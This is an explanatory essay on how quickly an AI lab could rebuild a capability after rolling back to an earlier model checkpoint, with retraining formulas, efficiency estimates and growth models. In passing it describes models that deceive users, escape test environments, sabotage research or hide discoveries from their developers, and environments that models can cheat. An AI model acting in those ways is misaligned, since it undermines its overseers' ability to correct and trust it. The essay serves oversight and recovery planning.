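# How quickly an AI lab regains a capability after reverting to an earlier model

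## What a lab loses and keeps when it reverts to an earlier checkpoint

AI labs save copies of their models, called checkpoints, throughout training. A rollback is a decision to withdraw the current model and work from an earlier checkpoint. A lab might choose this after finding that its newest model deceives users, escapes restricted test environments, or has picked up a dangerous skill such as breaking into computer networks. The lab still has its computers, data and staff, so it can train its way back to the capability it gave up. Recovery time runs from the rollback until the lab again has a model with that capability. Anything the lab hopes to do without the dangerous model, such as tracing the fault or building better monitoring, has to be done in that time.

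### Training stages and checkpoints

Most of the models at issue are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts little by little. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text and code. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant or agent, mainly through two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

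*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the team built six models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. It then went through about 1.9 trillion tokens of "mid-training", which continues pretraining on more carefully chosen material and longer documents. Pretraining used most of the computation. Post-training took 13.3 days, with 8.6 for supervised fine-tuning and 4.7 for RL. This excludes the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran trials and waited for machines, so the calendar time was longer.

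A checkpoint generally holds the model's parameters, the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates them), and a record of training progress, according to *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026). These let a lab resume training where it stopped. If it has only the parameters, it can still run the model or start a new kind of training on it.

Labs save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the developers of Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, saved one every 48 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that 23 training runs that ended abnormally on a cluster of 504 processors lost an average of 0.98 hours of progress. Restarts like these are easy because the lab replays the same data through the same code. A lab that rolls back for safety has to change something before it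 retrains, since the same data and code would give it the model it had just withdrawn.

### Three depths of rollback

The depth of a rollback is the amount of training it undoes. The natural points to return to are between training stages, and some developers publish a checkpoint at each. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists checkpoints for the open model Instella-MoE after pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and RL.

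The shallowest rollback undoes only the latest RL. The lab returns to the last checkpoint before it, keeping all earlier training, and runs the RL again with different tasks, scoring or safeguards. Restarting RL from a saved checkpoint is ordinary practice. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate RL runs, with no shared weights, that started from two fine-tuned checkpoints and produced two different models.

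Rolling back to a slightly earlier checkpoint may lose little capability. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated matters too. They then searched the saved checkpoints for the last one without significant signs of this wider misbehaviour. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by that checkpoint. In five of the seven runs where the misbehaviour appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill; the other two would have kept 75% and 87%. These runs trained one narrow skill for 40 steps, far less training than months of RL at a large company. The result also applies only when the fault can be separated from the skill. If a lab withdrew its model because it was too good at hacking, no checkpoint would have the skill without the danger.

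A deeper rollback undoes all post-training and returns to the pretrained base. For the K2 Team, that would mean repeating about two weeks of machine time. Where the base ends depends partly on naming, though. The K2 Team counts mid-training as a stage before post-training, while *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the Laguna coding models, describes it as the first part of post-training. The K2 Team also put records of AI agents at work into its mid-training data. If a lab that did the same became worried about how its model behaves as an agent, it might find that its base checkpoint already contains some of the training it wants to undo.

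The deepest rollback considered here returns to the previous model generation, so recovery includes a new pretraining run. Training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a rollback is this deep. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, and the company had released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 in between. Going back from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5 would therefore not have undone a full pretraining run.

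How far back a lab must revert depends on when the fault entered. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching and correcting misaligned models, proposes that developers first identify the approximate cause and then rewind fine-tuning "as far as is needed". In easy cases, the cause might be one badly designed reward or one batch of poorly labelled data. In hard cases, according to the essay, each attempt could mean discarding large parts of an expensive run. Foretellix CTO Blog's *V and V takes on pacing the frontier*, written by an engineer who spent decades verifying chips and self-driving cars, treats finding the "last known-good checkpoint" as a separate problem. A lab needs to know which checkpoints it trained while a contaminated environment was active, and it must have tested thoroughly throughout training, or the checkpoint it marked as good may be faulty.

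### Pauses and withdrawn products

Pausing a model and withdrawing a product both resemble a rollback, but neither returns the model to an earlier checkpoint. In a pause, the lab stops using or training a model for a while. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause of an internal model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI suspended access, trained the model further and added monitoring, then restored limited access. The post lists "pause" and "roll back" as separate options. A lab can also withdraw or cancel a product. When OpenAI dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it planned to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

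After either measure, the capability returns as soon as the lab lifts the restriction, with no retraining. The same is true of a rollback if the lab keeps access to the withdrawn weights. Recovery is therefore delayed only if the lab deletes those weights or keeps to its decision not to use them.

### What survives and what goes

| Asset | After a rollback | Bearing on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Stay | The lab can spend as much computation on the second attempt as on the first |
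| Code and training methods | Stay, if the lab trusts them | The lab need not repeat the experiments that produced them |
| Datasets and training tasks | Stay, if the lab trusts them | Training can restart without a new round of collection |
| Outputs of the withdrawn model | Stay, if the lab trusts them | They can serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning |
| Staff | Stay | They remember what worked and what failed |
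| Weights of the withdrawn model | Go | The lab must repeat the training that produced them |
| Research help from the withdrawn model | Goes | Research slows to the pace the older model allows |

The weights are a small part of what a development project produces. The K2 Team's largest model takes up 758 gigabytes. Across all six models, the team also released 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and the logs of 58 training runs so that others could reproduce the work. Large companies don't publish such records, but they have good reason to keep them. Laguna's developer has a traceable history of every training run, which any researcher in the company can copy and adapt. Someone outside the core post-training team ran the early imitation-learning stages for the smaller Laguna model using the larger model's recipe with minor changes, even though the two models have entirely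 different weights.

Saved outputs can be nearly as useful as the methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning (RL), describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a little supervised fine-tuning, then RL, then fine-tuning on the RL-trained model's best answers, then more RL. A lab that has rolled back to a point before its RL can likewise fine-tune on the withdrawn model's best answers, which it already has. Imitating a good answer is usually easier than discovering one by trial and error.

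A lab that reverts to an earlier model now loses more research help than it would have a few years ago. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026, and that the share of its research and development work that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. A lab that reverts loses only the difference between the two models, because it can put the older one back to work. Some of the rise probably reflects staff learning to delegate, a skill they would keep. The fictional scenario AI 2027 imagines a much larger gap. Its company shuts down a model that speeds up AI research 70-fold, restarts the previous one, and builds a more transparent replacement that speeds up research 20-fold.

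### What counts as regained

A lab has fully regained a capability when its rebuilt model matches the withdrawn one in benchmark score, computation per task, and reliability. Claims of quick recovery often rest on the score alone, though a lab can match its old model in one respect long before it matches it in the others. If the new model needs four times as much computation for each task, the lab can run only a quarter as many copies on the same chips, which is a real loss of capability for a lab that uses its models as researchers. Differences in reliability are easy to overlook because they may look small on a test of single steps. On a job with twenty steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about 82% of the time, while one at 95% succeeds about 36% of the time.

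Recovery time consists of retraining time, when the lab repeats training with methods it still has, and rediscovery time, when it works out again the methods it lost or set aside. Rediscovery should usually take less time than the first discovery, because staff remember much of what they did, know the capability is possible, and can use better tools and prompting to close part of the gap without training.

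The search for a missing method can overlap with retraining, and how much depends on the method. The K2 Team made its main pretraining decisions in advance, using small-scale experiments, because the full run is too expensive for trial and error. A lab that has lost a pretraining method must therefore find it, or a substitute, before the long run begins, which adds the search time to the training time. A lab that has lost a post-training method can look for it on smaller or older models while pretraining runs, so the search adds no time if it succeeds before pretraining ends.

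A lab can lose a method without deleting any files. In AI 2027, the withdrawn model has largely worked out how to read the internal workings of neural networks and has hidden this from the company. Researchers learn of it only by questioning frozen copies of the model separately and comparing the answers. A lab can also give up a method on purpose because it caused the trouble. The company in the story makes its replacement model reason in plain English, which its staff can read, and accepts that the model is weaker as a result.

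### Assets the lab no longer trusts

The table's condition, "if the lab trusts them", can greatly affect recovery time. Once AI writes most of a company's code and produces much of its training data, a lab that withdraws a model for deceptive behaviour has to ask what else that model worked on. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, and Anthropic's essay raises the possibility of models that sabotage the research they assist with. A lab that took these warnings seriously might discard code, datasets and training tasks that had nothing wrong with them.

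OpenAI has described a harmless case in which a fault travelled through such assets. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The habit spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone knew the cause. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and training forward with the same reward and data would have brought the habit back. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data instead.

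That repair took little work because a lab can search a dataset for the word "goblin". With deliberate sabotage, there would be no such word to search for, and a lab that suspected it would have to choose between checking everything and starting afresh. For training tasks, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, quoted in the Foretellix post, has suggested a middle option, in which labs go through the environments they used for earlier generations, fix or remove every one that a model could cheat, and train again on the rest. The lab then keeps most of its material, but its staff have to spend time inspecting it.

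A lab that distrusts the model it withdrew may also have to roll back further than it intended. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that software, largely other AI models, produced them. If a company had generated a corpus like that with a model it later withdrew, and pretrained the successor on it, undoing post-training would not remove the influence of the suspect data. The company would need a new corpus and a new pretraining run. One lab could therefore recover in a couple of weeks while another with the same chips and the same withdrawn model took many months, depending on how much of the model's output each was willing to keep.

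## Calculating the time to retrain when methods and data survive

A lab that trusts everything it kept after a rollback only has to repeat the training it undid. A simple formula gives a first estimate of how long that takes:

Retraining time = serial part + (original run length − serial part) ÷ (compute ratio × efficiency gain)

The original run length is the number of days the original training took. The serial part is how many of those days extra chips could not have saved. The compute ratio is the computing power the lab gives the rerun divided by the computing power it used originally. The efficiency gain is the improvement in the lab's methods and data since then, so a gain of 1.5 means the lab can reach the same capability with two-thirds of the computation. The compute ratio times the efficiency gain is the increase in effective compute, which is physical computation adjusted for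 how well the lab uses it.

Part of retraining is serial because some steps have to wait for others. Each small update to a model's weights starts from the result of the previous one. With more chips, a lab can process more examples per update and so make fewer updates, but beyond a certain number of examples the benefit tapers off. The chips also have to exchange results at every update, which takes a larger share of the time as the number of chips grows. RL is also limited because a model writes its attempt at a task one token after another. If an agent needs three hours for a task, a round of such tasks takes at least three hours on any number of chips. The lab can start the next round early, but the model then learns from attempts by an older version of itself.

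Some serial days don't depend on chips, because staff test the checkpoint from each stage and prepare data before they start the next.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on AI systems that improve their own software, similarly argues that a twofold efficiency gain lets a lab train an equally capable model in half the time, if it can spread the work over enough chips. Labs normally use such gains to train a more capable model in the same time. A lab that only wants its old capability back can use the whole gain to finish sooner.

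### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the original run took 90 days, 10 of them serial, and that the lab now has twice the compute and methods that are 1.5 times as efficient. The other 80 days shrink by a factor of three, to about 27, so the rerun takes about 37 days. If the lab has the same improved methods but can spare only half the original compute, the 80 days stretch to about 107, and the rerun takes about 117 days, longer than the original run.

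| Illustration | Original run (days) | Serial part (days) | Compute ratio | Efficiency gain | Retraining time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, twice the compute | 90 | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 37 |
| Full run, old methods unchanged | 90 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Full run, longer serial part | 90 | 30 | 2 | 1.5 | 50 |
| Full run, half the compute | 90 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 117 |
| RL stage only, twice the compute | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 10 |

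The serial part of training sets a minimum time that more hardware can't reduce. With ten times the original compute, the 90-day run would still take about 18 days, 10 of them serial. Tripling effective compute cuts the RL stage only from 20 days to 10, because 5 of the original 20 days were serial. With the same tripling, a lab that had to repeat the full run and then the RL stage would need about 47 days.

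### How fast training gets cheaper

The efficiency gain depends on how fast methods improve and how long ago the lab settled on the original recipe, its combination of data, model design and training settings. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, it rises about 2.4-fold (the square root of six) in half a year. Published estimates of the annual gain range from about 2-fold to 60-fold, largely because the studies measured different things.

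The lower figures come from pretraining. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to relate how well each model predicted text to its size and the amount of its training data. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year. This figure is now historical. The data end before companies began training models to reason at length, and they leave out post-training, the source of much recent improvement.

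*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. To separate the effect of better recipes from that of larger training runs, the researchers compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in a generation share a recipe but differ in size, so the comparison shows how much capability extra computation adds. The researchers attributed the remaining improvement across the industry to better recipes, and estimated a sixfold gain each year. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama models are used. It is 4 with only Llama 2 and 20 with only Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. When the researchers tracked the models with the best recipes instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9.

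Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save a great deal of computation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Fine-tuning on a withdrawn model's saved answers is a form of distillation, so an estimate that leaves distillation out probably overstates the computation a lab would need to recover a capability.

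The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes distilled models. For various scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the post finds the least computation any model had needed to reach each score, then measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was close to 60-fold. The author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

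MIRI's figure is the closest match to a rollback because it measures what it takes to reach a capability that somebody has already reached. The developers it covers knew their target was achievable, and some could train on the outputs of earlier models. A lab that has rolled back has both advantages, along with its own code and records.

The comparison has a weakness because the post compares different companies. If the first company to reach a score used a wasteful recipe, the next one appears to have made a breakthrough. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared about a week after xAI's Grok 3, scored in the same band, and had used an estimated tenth or so of the computation. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week, and a lab repeating its own efficient run would have no such waste to remove. In the comments,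 a critic argued that Grok 3 and one Llama model were driving the results. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted this and agreed that threefold was too low for catching up, but still thought the post's method overstated the rate, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks.

The post avoids the problem of comparing companies by checking two models from the same Chinese developer, Qwen. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training computation, equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction a year. However, the newer model wrote so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run, even though the price per token was similar. Qwen had therefore not fully matched its older model when judged by computation per task as well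 as by score.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate a much lower figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from small models one at a time, measured the effect of each, and extrapolated to the much larger runs of 2023. They estimated a gain of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which almost all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger runs, so much of the measured progress came from companies spending more on ideas they already had.

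This matters for a rerun because a recent recipe already includes both changes. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM and not at all when compared with a basic Transformer. A lab repeating last year's run at the same size should therefore count only the improvements it has found since. It also can't multiply their separate gains to get the total. When the researchers combined changes they had tested separately, the total gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplication predicted 21.7-fold. The study leaves out RL and did not test better data, and most of the recent gains may come from these.

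Epoch AI's essay guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year when post-training is included, with a range of 2 to 50, and argues that most of the improvement probably comes from better data. If so, a lab that discarded recent data because the withdrawn model had helped produce it would also lose the efficiency gained from that data.

The table applies these rates to the 90-day run with 10 serial days, assuming the same compute as before and a six-month-old recipe.

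| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time to repeat the run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Tested changes to model design and training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 65 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining only, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 56 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores, without distilled models | 6 | 43 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 35 |
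| MIRI | Least computation to reach a given score, with distilled models | 16 to 60 | 30 to 20 |

The highest annual rate is almost 30 times the lowest, but the retraining times differ only about threefold, because half a year is too short for the rates to produce very different gains and the serial days are the same in every row. Six months is a reasonable age to assume for a recipe. A lab settles its recipe before the run begins, so the recipe is already several months old after three months of training and then testing. Recipes for RL may be newer. At threefold a year, a two-month-old RL recipe would bring a gain of only 1.2, but the 20-day stage in the example would take about 11 days instead of 10.

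### How much compute a lab could give the rerun

The lab has more control over the compute ratio. AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies, over periods that ended in 2025. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. A lab repeating a known recipe needs much less of that work, so it could move many of the chips used for it to the rerun.

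The most compute a company like OpenAI could give a rerun is probably between three and ten times the original. Epoch AI estimates that the company's research and development computing in 2024 came to about $5 billion, and Denain and Wu estimate that its final runs came to about $500 million. If the final runs had been spread evenly over the year, they would have used a tenth of the research computing, and a rerun could have had ten times as much. But a final run uses a much larger share of a company's chips while it is under way. If all $500 million had fallen within four months, final runs would have taken about 30% of the research computing in those months, assuming even total spending through the year. Moving everything else to the rerun would then have raised its compute only about threefold. Even this range may be optimistic, because a single run needs chips with fast connections between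 them, and a company's experiments may run on older chips or in other buildings.

Labs also keep adding chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, capacity doubles every six months, so a lab could repeat a six-month-old run on twice the computing capacity while using the same share of its chips. The worked example therefore describes a lab that has expanded its capacity as fast as OpenAI for half a year and improved its methods at roughly the slowest rate in the table.

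Chips that serve customers are harder to reassign because taking them away reduces revenue. They made up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The share seems lower at Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Training, research and staff use of its own models took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion total. A company with a similar split could speed up a rerun considerably without taking chips from its paid services.

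However, the lab would need the same chips to speed up a rerun and to find out what went wrong. Tracing a fault through training requires running the model many times and training altered copies of it, and building better monitoring also takes computing power. A lab that used all its chips for the rerun might finish in 37 days but learn little about the fault. If it gave the rerun half the original compute and used the rest for the investigation, the rerun would take 117 days.

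### Rebuilding after sabotage

Writers on military strategy have considered a harsher case, in which an enemy forces the loss. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states could stop one another from gaining a decisive lead in AI by threatening sabotage. Their options include bribing or coercing insiders to tamper with model weights or training data, hacking a rival's training runs, and attacking the cooling or power supply of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten any project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a response to the proposal, notes that such threats rest on the assumption that a successful strike would forestall the development of smarter-than-human AI.

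The time to retrain depends on what the attacker destroys. If the lab in the worked example lost only its weights and kept the same chips, with a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, it would need about 63 days to rebuild the weights. If it also lost nine-tenths of its chips, it would need about 543 days, or a year and a half. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models attacks on chips in much more detail and finds that even extensive ones would delay the United States and China by only a few years. It covers only attacks on computing hardware, so it gives no figure for lost weights.

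*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, comes closer to a rollback. It suggests that countries might have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones, and it asks how long a country that broke such an agreement would need to catch up (the "breakout time"). It warns that the breakout time could be very short, even with limited computing power, if AI systems can automate AI research. It leaves open how much the breakout time depends on algorithmic secrets, meaning training methods that only a few companies know. The formula suggests these secrets matter a great deal, since a company that still has the recipe can start its rerun at once.

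Tampering could delay a lab longer than destruction. The lab would have to do the same checks as one that suspects its own model of sabotage, and those could take longer than the training.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the run succeeds the first time, but some runs fail. The hardware failures described earlier add about an hour each and barely change the total, but a run that finishes with disappointing results can add weeks. If one run in four failed at the very end and the lab had to start it again, the average time in the worked example would rise from 37 days to about 49.

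The risk of failure is probably higher if the lab uses its newer methods. Epoch AI's essay cites Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. OpenAI does trial runs before an important run to catch such problems, and Epoch AI's figure for final runs excludes these trials. A cautious lab could repeat the old recipe exactly and give up the efficiency gain. In the example, the run would then take 50 days instead of 37, which might be worth it to avoid a failure that sets the lab back a month. Chan and colleagues mention more efficient training as one way to shorten long runs, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

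Debugging time is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. A rerun with changed data or safeguards would have some of the same problems, and the serial part of the original run may not include the time they take.

The formula also assumes that the lab wants the same model back, but a lab that reverted because of deceptive behaviour wants a different one. Choosing what to change and testing whether the change worked can take weeks, even if the extra computation is small. If the new model has the same fault, the lab has to start again. A lab that withdrew a model because it was too good at hacking may not want that skill back, and the formula then estimates how long a rival with the same recipe, or a later management with different priorities, would need to recreate it.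 That estimate is rough, because the efficiency rates come from text prediction and from averages over many benchmarks, and the computation needed to train hacking skill may fall at a different rate.

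## Growth models of recovery when AI does the research

The retraining formula applies to a lab that still has every method it used. A lab that has discarded some methods, perhaps because the withdrawn model invented them, has to find replacements. AI now does much of the research at the leading companies, so how quickly the lab finds them depends partly on the model it has gone back to. Each replacement may make the lab's AI better at finding the next. Economists and AI researchers have built growth models of this feedback to work out whether AI could improve itself faster and faster. The same growth models can be used to estimate how long a lab would take to recover.

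### The software-only feedback loop

AI systems that do research can improve the software behind AI, and better software gives the lab a larger or more capable automated workforce on the same chips. This software-only feedback loop speeds up if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and otherwise fades.

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

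Rate of software improvement = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

A stands for the quality of the lab's software and E for the amount of research labour, human or automated. The exponent λ shows how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they make less than twice as much because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year, and if it is higher, the percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

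Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets the lab run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Substituting A for E in the equation makes the percentage growth rate of software proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates if the returns to research effort, r = λ ÷ β, are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1.

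Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and values above 1 would mean acceleration after full automation. The 90% credible intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates across the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with a recent estimate of training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

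These figures also give a rough recovery time. Suppose a fully automated lab had reached ten times today's pace, then rolled back and lost as much progress as labs now make in a year. That is about 2.7 doublings, so its pace would fall to about 4.9 times today's. It would need about 1.8 months to regain the lost progress, plus any training time. In this model, regaining the progress takes exactly as long as making it the first time, because the lab starts from the same software with the same workforce.

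The estimates of r are weak, and Ho and Whitfill say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They measured research labour by counting people who had published in a field, which can miss people in neighbouring fields. Compute also grew quickly over the period, so it may account for some of the progress credited to researchers. In that case, r would be lower for a lab with a fixed stock of chips.

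The average λ of 1.40 looks too high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because people duplicate work and have to coordinate. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues note that most estimates of r leave out gains from post-training, which would raise r. They also warn that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

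### The time to rediscover lost methods

Labs have not yet automated all their research, so a recovery estimate for the near future needs a formula that allows for partial help. Suppose a lab loses methods that human researchers would take L months to find without AI. With AI help, the lab works at some multiple of that pace, which is its research speed multiplier. The multiplier starts at m0, the level the older model supports, and climbs in a straight line to m1, the level before the rollback, as the lab regains what it lost. Each small piece of progress takes its human-pace time divided by the multiplier at that moment, and adding up all the pieces gives:

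Rediscovery time = L × ln(m1 ÷ m0) ÷ (m1 − m0)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows three illustrations, not forecasts, for a lab that has lost 12 months of human-pace progress. The speeds of 20 and 70 come from the fictional scenario AI 2027.

| Research speed multiplier | Rediscovery if each regained method helps at once | Rediscovery if all the help comes from the older model | Total with a 50-day rerun afterwards |
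|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, rising to 2 | 7.7 months | 10 months | 283 to 354 days |
| 2, rising to 10 | 2.4 months | 6 months | 123 to 233 days |
| 20, rising to 70 | 9 days | 18 days | 59 to 68 days |

The straight-line climb is a simplification, but it has little effect on the results. If speed rises by equal percentages instead of equal amounts, as in Chan and colleagues' model, the three results in the second column become 7.8 months, 3 months and 10 days.

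The assumption that each regained method helps at once matters more. It is reasonable for better prompts, better tools for AI agents and code that runs the existing model more efficiently. But a better pretraining recipe doesn't make the lab's AI smarter until the lab has trained a model with it. If the lab lost only methods of that kind, the older model supplies all the help until the rerun ends, and rediscovery takes L ÷ m0. The third column gives these longer times. A real lab would probably fall between the two columns.

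The last column adds the rerun from the earlier worked example, in which a lab with twice the original compute and no gain in efficiency repeats a 90-day run in 50 days. Rediscovery takes most of the time at the lowest research speeds, but at the highest speeds the rerun, which faster research can hardly shorten, takes about three-quarters of the total or more. If the lab lost only post-training methods, it could search for them during the rerun, and the fastest case would take only the 50 days of training.

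A very fast lab could lower this minimum a little by delaying the rerun. At 20 times human pace, one extra week of research yields about 20 weeks' worth of improvements. If training efficiency improves threefold a year at human pace, the rerun would take about 36 days instead of 50, saving 14 days for a 7-day delay. The lab could delay again, with smaller savings each time, until only the serial part of the run remained. A lab working at 1.2 times human pace would save about one day by waiting a week.

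L is smaller for a lab whose staff remember their earlier work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a study by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a long-running public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up, though METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

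According to the interviews, most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. At 16 hours per 1%, the 33-fold speed-up works out to about 5,600 hours of work. Someone who already knew the 82 successful ideas could skip most of it. If staff remembered enough to skip two-thirds of the search, L would fall from 12 months to 4, and each rediscovery time in the table would fall to a third. The saving would be smaller for methods that the withdrawn model found and the staff never understood.

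### What retraining does to the feedback loop

The table treats retraining as a one-time event. In a continuing feedback loop, a lab has to train a new model every time it wants to use better pretraining methods. A Forethought research note gives two very different answers to the question of how much this would slow the loop.

Forethought's central guess is that, once AI does all the research, software must double in quality about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. A short theoretical argument adds the time needed to train new models. Each development cycle consists of improving the software and training a new model with it, so doubling the pace of the whole cycle requires halving the time for both steps. Five software doublings halve the time for the improvement step, and one more, spent on shorter runs,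 halves the time for training. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Retraining has a larger effect when progress accelerates faster. If software had to double only once before the pace of progress doubled, retraining would raise that to two doublings, and acceleration would take twice as long. Chan and colleagues' average figures imply about 2.6 doublings, which retraining would raise to about 3.6, so acceleration would take roughly 40% longer.

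Forethought's other answer comes from two spreadsheet models. Both begin just after a lab has trained an AI that can do all its research, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. In one, the lab does no retraining, spends all its compute on research, and benefits from each discovery immediately. In the other, it spends half its compute on research and half on continuously training AI with the latest methods. Both models run until capability becomes infinite, which would not happen in a real system, so the results are useful mainly for comparison.

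| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day initial run | Months with retraining, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long with a 100-day initial run, and about twice as long with a 30-day run, or 2.5 times in the fastest case. The delay is largest at the start because the new training has to add noticeably to the 100 days of training the model already has. After 60 days of the 100-day version, total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold, even though the lab's methods have improved much more.

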